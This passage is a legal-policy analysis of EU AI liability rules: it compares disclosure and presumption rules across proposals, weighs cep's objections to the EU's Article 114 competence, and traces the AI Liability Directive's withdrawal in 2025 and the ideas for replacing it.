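|---|---|---|---|
| Who can request evidence | Claimants and people considering a claim | Claimants | Claimants and defendants |
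| From whom | Providers and users of high-risk AI systems, including some that are not defendants | The defendant | The opposing party |
| If the defendant withholds it | The court presumes a breach of duty | The court presumes a defect | The court presumes a defect |
| Causal link that the court can presume | Between the breach and the AI system's output | Between the defect and the damage | Between the defect and the damage |

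Defendants now have the right to request evidence from claimants, as cep wanted. A manufacturer has to show why it needs the evidence to counter the claim, and the claimant must then disclose what is necessary and proportionate. Under the recitals, courts should prevent non-specific searches (Council of the European Union, 2024). The developer might therefore obtain the pedestrian's phone records for the minutes around the accident, but probably not everything on her phone.

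The two sides still face different consequences for withholding evidence. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer does so, while national law determines what happens if the pedestrian withholds her phone records. This imbalance is easier to defend than the one cep criticised, because the pedestrian still bears the basic burden of proof and the manufacturer usually holds far more of the evidence.

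The lawmakers partly clarified "likely". According to the recitals, national courts often demand a high degree of probability, which would undermine the right to compensation in complex cases, so the claimant has to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. This standard is lower than the usual one in countries whose courts demand a high degree of probability, although the directive sets no numerical threshold. The four factors for complexity remain, and the articles still do not define "plausibility".

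Other changes favour claimants. Courts may now accept reasons other than technical or scientific complexity for finding proof excessively difficult, though complexity remains the main example. Claimants who rely on this rule no longer have to show separately that the product contributed to the damage. Courts can also require a party to present its evidence in an easily understandable form if the cost and effort are proportionate, which may reduce what some victims spend on experts.

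The directive leaves disclosure before a lawsuit, and disclosure by third parties, to national law. Where national law provides for neither, the pedestrian has to sue the manufacturer before she can obtain its records, and she has no right to the delivery company's logs in that lawsuit, even if they are the best evidence of what the robot did.

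## The EU's power to legislate and the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. The Commission based both liability proposals on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which allows laws that bring national rules closer together to improve the internal market. Helping injured people win their cases is not enough by itself to justify a law under this article. Kullas and Harta's main legal objection to the AI Liability Directive was that they doubted it would improve the internal market.

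### Costs, profits and the internal market

Kullas and Harta accepted part of the Commission's reasoning. The EU may act before national laws diverge, provided that new trade barriers are likely and the EU law aims to prevent them. It may also harmonise only part of a subject, such as the rules of proof. But a law based on Article 114 must remove either obstacles to the free movement of goods and services or appreciable distortions of competition, and they thought common rules of proof would do neither.

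Suppose Portuguese courts presume that a developer's mistake caused an accident and German courts do not. A German company can still sell the same delivery robot in both countries, so by cep's argument the difference does not obstruct trade. On competition, Kullas and Harta relied on a 2000 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice struck down a ban on tobacco advertising. As they read it, national differences appreciably distort competition if they lead to different production costs, but not if they only affect profits. The German company may lose more lawsuits in Portugal and earn less there, but its production costs are the same.

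This distinction is hard to maintain for liability. If the company expects to pay €40 in compensation for each robot it sells in Portugal and €10 for each one in Germany, it will budget for these sums as it does for batteries. Harta and Mazzone themselves expected manufacturers to pass higher insurance premiums on to customers. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) also lists legal advice, risk management and, in some cases, costly changes to the technology for individual countries. Having to fit extra sensors to the robots it sells in Portugal would raise the company's production costs.

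The brief omits a better argument for cep's conclusion. The law of the country where the damage occurs normally governs a claim, so all companies that sell robots in Portugal face the same rules there, wherever they are based, and none gains an advantage over the others. Companies that sell across the EU still bear the cost of learning about, and insuring against, up to 27 sets of rules. The Commission therefore had a stronger case on obstacles to trade than on distorted competition, especially for small firms without a legal department. It estimated that 19 percent of the smallest AI companies did business across borders, compared with 68 percent of large ones, though language and sales networks probably explain much of that gap.

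The survey that opens the Commission's proposal gives its case little support. In 2020, 43 percent of companies that planned to use AI but had not yet done so named liability as an obstacle, making it the most important external one. But the figure covers liability in general, so it does not show that companies minded the differences between countries' liability rules. A directive that helped victims win more cases could also have made companies more worried about liability.

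The European Commission also pointed to the national AI strategies of Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal, which mentioned initiatives to clarify liability. Such mentions are much weaker evidence of coming legislation than a bill would be, and the Polish strategy described international consensus as the best way to arrive at new rules. According to a study for the Commission, harmonisation would raise the production value of the relevant cross-border trade by 5 to 7 percent. The study's baseline was a future in which member states might change their laws separately, so the estimate depends on how far they would have done so.

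The Commission acknowledged that most of the AI systems concerned were not yet on the market and that no cases involving them had reached the courts. In its consultation, 44 of 85 business respondents disagreed that it was uncertain how national liability rules would apply to AI, while 27 agreed. The Commission suspected that businesses were thinking of themselves as defendants and forgetting that they could also be victims. That may be true, but the internal market argument was based on companies' fears as defendants.

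Some of the directive's supporters later praised it in terms that support cep's argument. In an *Open Letter to the European Commission* (2025), civil society groups wrote that AI liability legislation "is not about market access", because companies would have no extra obligations to meet before selling their systems. Kai Zenner, an aide to Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, told the law firm Simmons & Simmons (2025) that the directive required no changes to how companies design or produce AI. If the directive changed neither market access nor production, the Commission's case for using Article 114 depended almost entirely on legal certainty.

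### The same legal basis for product liability

Harta and Mazzone had no such doubts about the Product Liability proposal. They called the question of competence "unproblematic" because a directive on product liability already existed, and only EU lawmakers can change EU law.

This is a good reason for letting the EU redefine a product or extend the list of liable companies. It is a weaker reason for letting it impose the disclosure duty, because the 1985 directive contained no such duty, as Harta and Mazzone themselves noted. The duty was as new in product liability law as in the AI Liability Directive, and it would affect manufacturers' profits in the same way. cep could have argued that disclosure was a minor part of a law that harmonised liability itself, whereas the AI Liability Directive dealt only with evidence and proof, but neither brief draws this distinction.

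The EU had also relied on Article 114 for earlier laws with disclosure rules, such as the Representative Actions Directive of 2020, which lets organisations sue on behalf of consumers. These precedents make cep's word "doubtful" more accurate than a flat denial of competence would have been, though they do not prove that the AI Liability Directive would have survived a challenge.

### Disclosure and national procedure

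Kullas and Harta also thought the AI Liability Directive interfered too much with national law by requiring disclosure before a lawsuit and by setting the consequences for a defendant who refuses. They compared it with the Damages Directive of 2014, which helps victims of cartels and other breaches of competition law claim compensation.

The Damages Directive requires only that someone who sues a cartel for overcharging them can ask the court for the cartel's documents. Austria went no further. Germany also gave people who suspect they were overcharged a separate right to the evidence, which they can enforce without suing for damages. Both countries complied with the directive, and Harta and Mazzone saw no sign that the difference had caused problems.

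The two proposals of 2022 would have treated these national models differently, as cep read them:

| | Disclosure only during a lawsuit, as in Austria | Disclosure before a lawsuit as well, as in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Damages Directive | Sufficient | Allowed |
| AI Liability Directive | Not sufficient | Required, at least as a power of the courts |
| Product Liability proposal | Required | Forbidden |

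Germany's existing procedures would not have been enough for AI claims either. German law has an "action by stages", in which the claimant sues for information and compensation together and names the sum later. But the Federal Court of Justice held in 2023 that this action is generally not available to people who want information only to improve their chances in court. The German parliament would have had to create a new right, as it did for victims of cartels.

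Kullas and Harta called the requirement disproportionate, although they acknowledged that judges could have refused some requests made before a lawsuit. They wanted to let each member state decide the matter. Doing so would have removed the part of the directive that best helped victims find out whom to sue, a purpose they approved of. In a country without early disclosure, a pedestrian would have had to choose between suing the robot's developer and suing its operator before seeing any records, and might have had to pay the legal costs of the one she wrongly sued.

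The brief also doesn't make clear whether cep would accept early disclosure in an amended text. In a later passage comparing the two proposals, Kullas and Harta called early disclosure "acceptable" because fault-based claims differ so much from product liability claims. This is not quite consistent with their earlier statement, although the two can be reconciled, since a rule may fit well with other EU law and still demand too much of the member states.

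Kullas and Harta's objection to fixed consequences is more convincing. They opposed a compulsory presumption of a breach of duty and preferred the approach of the Damages Directive, which obliges member states to provide effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties but lets them choose which. A compulsory presumption would have forced any country without one in its law to create a special procedure for AI cases or change its procedure for all cases. The drawback of cep's approach is that a penalty such as a fine punishes the developer but does not help the pedestrian prove anything. Countries could still have chosen the presumption, however, and combined it with a fine.

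### Minimum and full harmonisation

cep judged the proposals quite differently on how much freedom they left to national parliaments. Kullas and Harta praised the AI Liability Directive for its minimum harmonisation, which let member states go further in favour of claimants. They also welcomed the fact that it left the definition of causality and the types of damage to national law. Harta and Mazzone criticised the Product Liability proposal for its full harmonisation. They did not object to full harmonisation as such, which had applied to product liability since 1985, but to combining it with rules on how courts obtain evidence. The 2024 Product Liability Directive, which leaves disclosure before a lawsuit to national law, met part of this criticism.

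Both judgments follow from cep's attachment to subsidiarity, but they make its internal market test under Article 114 harder to meet. The more freedom member states have to add their own rules, the less a directive helps a company that wants the same rules everywhere. Under the AI Liability Directive, Portugal could have kept a stronger presumption than Germany, and the robot maker would still have needed a lawyer in each country. The amendments cep suggested would have respected national procedure more fully, but they would also have widened these differences and made the directive even less likely to pass the test.

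### From announcement to withdrawal

The proposal never had strong support from national governments. At a workshop the European Commission held for them while preparing it, the great majority took no clear position. In July 2024 the Commission sent Parliament and the governments an updated text that matched the wording of the final AI Act. On 28 January 2025, the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU) and other industry associations called for the proposal's withdrawal, according to AmCham EU's *Industry calls for the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* (2025). They argued that the new Product Liability Directive already covered AI and that overlapping rules would hinder innovation.

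On 11 February 2025 the European Commission listed the AI Liability Directive among the proposals it intended to withdraw within six months. Its work programme for the year, *Arbeitsprogramm der Kommission für 2025* (2025), gives the reason as "no foreseeable agreement" and adds that the Commission would consider a new proposal or another approach. The Commission did not specify who disagreed, although for a data protection proposal on the same list it specified that it expected no agreement between Parliament and the member states. A week later, a Commission official told members of Parliament that the main reason for the withdrawal was the difficulty of the file, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*.

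Voss called the decision a disaster for companies and citizens, and said a "Wild West approach" would benefit only large technology companies. According to heise online's *EU Commission withdraws ePrivacy Regulation and AI Liability Directive*, the German digital industry association Bitkom welcomed the decision, saying that the AI Act and product liability law gave companies enough legal certainty. Bitkom's argument holds when a robot injures someone, but not when a recruitment system discriminates. The civil society groups pointed to this gap, and noted that product liability gives people no claim against a bank or public authority for using another company's AI system.

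Parliament was divided, even within Voss's centre-right group. Kroet (2025) reported in *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules* that on 18 February the political groups on the Internal Market Committee decided to keep working on the directive. Andreas Schwab, also from Voss's group, wanted to concentrate on the AI Act and look at liability again in two years. But Agence Europe reported in *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”* that on 20 May the committee voted by 32 to 15 for an opinion rejecting the proposal.

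Some opponents of the withdrawal suspected American pressure because the announcement coincided with a Paris summit at which US Vice President JD Vance criticised the EU's regulation of AI. Tiemo Wölken, a Social Democratic member of Parliament, went to court for access to the Commission's documents after it did not answer his requests, according to Euronews (2025). The timing alone is weak evidence of American pressure, since industry had asked for the withdrawal two weeks earlier. In Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the legal scholar Cristina Frattone considered American influence possible but noted that the proposal's prospects were already poor before the summit.

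### The Commission's reasons and cep's

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the decision before the Legal Affairs Committee on 9 April 2025. *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules* (Kroet, 2025) reports that she said the EU should fully implement the AI Act and simplify its existing digital rules before proposing new ones. She also said the directive would not have produced uniform rules, because member states implement directives in different ways. She preferred regulations, which apply directly and identically in every member state.

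Virkkunen was right that the rules would have remained fragmented. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* similarly criticises the directive for leaving fault, causation and damages to national law. Frattone also expected that companies would still have needed experts in each country's law, and concluded that the withdrawal hurt victims more than businesses. But fragmentation is a weak reason for having no directive at all, since without one there is not even a common minimum. Virkkunen's argument is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's position in 2022, when it called a directive the most suitable instrument because member states could fit the new rules into their own liability law.

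Virkkunen's complaint and cep's doubts about Article 114 were based on much the same weakness. The directive would have done little to create a single market. But Virkkunen wanted EU rules that leave less room for national differences, while Kullas and Harta had welcomed the choice of a directive and wanted it to leave more. A regulation would have given the EU a stronger case under Article 114, but it would also have imposed one set of procedural rules on 27 court systems, which Harta and Mazzone had criticised in the Product Liability proposal. The Commission did not question the EU's power to act in its work programme, and neither did Virkkunen in the remarks Kroet reported.

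The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published it in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025). Parliament could still have challenged it before the Court of Justice. Frattone had written in May that the court would probably uphold a withdrawal if the Commission gave adequate reasons for it. On 3 December the Legal Affairs Committee decided by a large majority not to sue. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, attributes this to firm opposition from the centre-right and a tactical decision by members on the left, who did not want to endanger another lawsuit over the Commission's withdrawal of a proposal on patents. The vote is therefore weak evidence of the committee's views on AI liability rules.

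### Ideas for a replacement

Broader rules had been suggested before the proposal was formally withdrawn. In September 2024 the European Parliament's research service recommended turning the directive into a regulation on liability for all software, combining strict and fault-based liability. This would have avoided disputes about whether a program counts as AI, and a simple program can do as much harm as a complex one. Zenner suggested an AI Liability Regulation, and the civil society groups asked for rules under which victims would not have to prove fault. In July 2025 the European Parliament published a study that favoured strict liability for high-risk AI systems, as Parliament had done in 2020.

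Strict liability would allow compensation when nobody was at fault, which easier proof would not. If a hospital and a developer both took every reasonable precaution and an AI system still harmed a patient, disclosing all the records would not reveal any fault. One EU rule on who pays in such cases would also help companies trading across borders more than common rules on evidence would, so it might satisfy cep's test for Article 114 more easily. However, it would replace far more national law. Frattone warned that strict liability could be disproportionate for users without technical expertise, and considered sector-specific rules more feasible. With such rules, the EU could make the operators of delivery robots strictly liable, for example, without having to settle the question for banks and employers.
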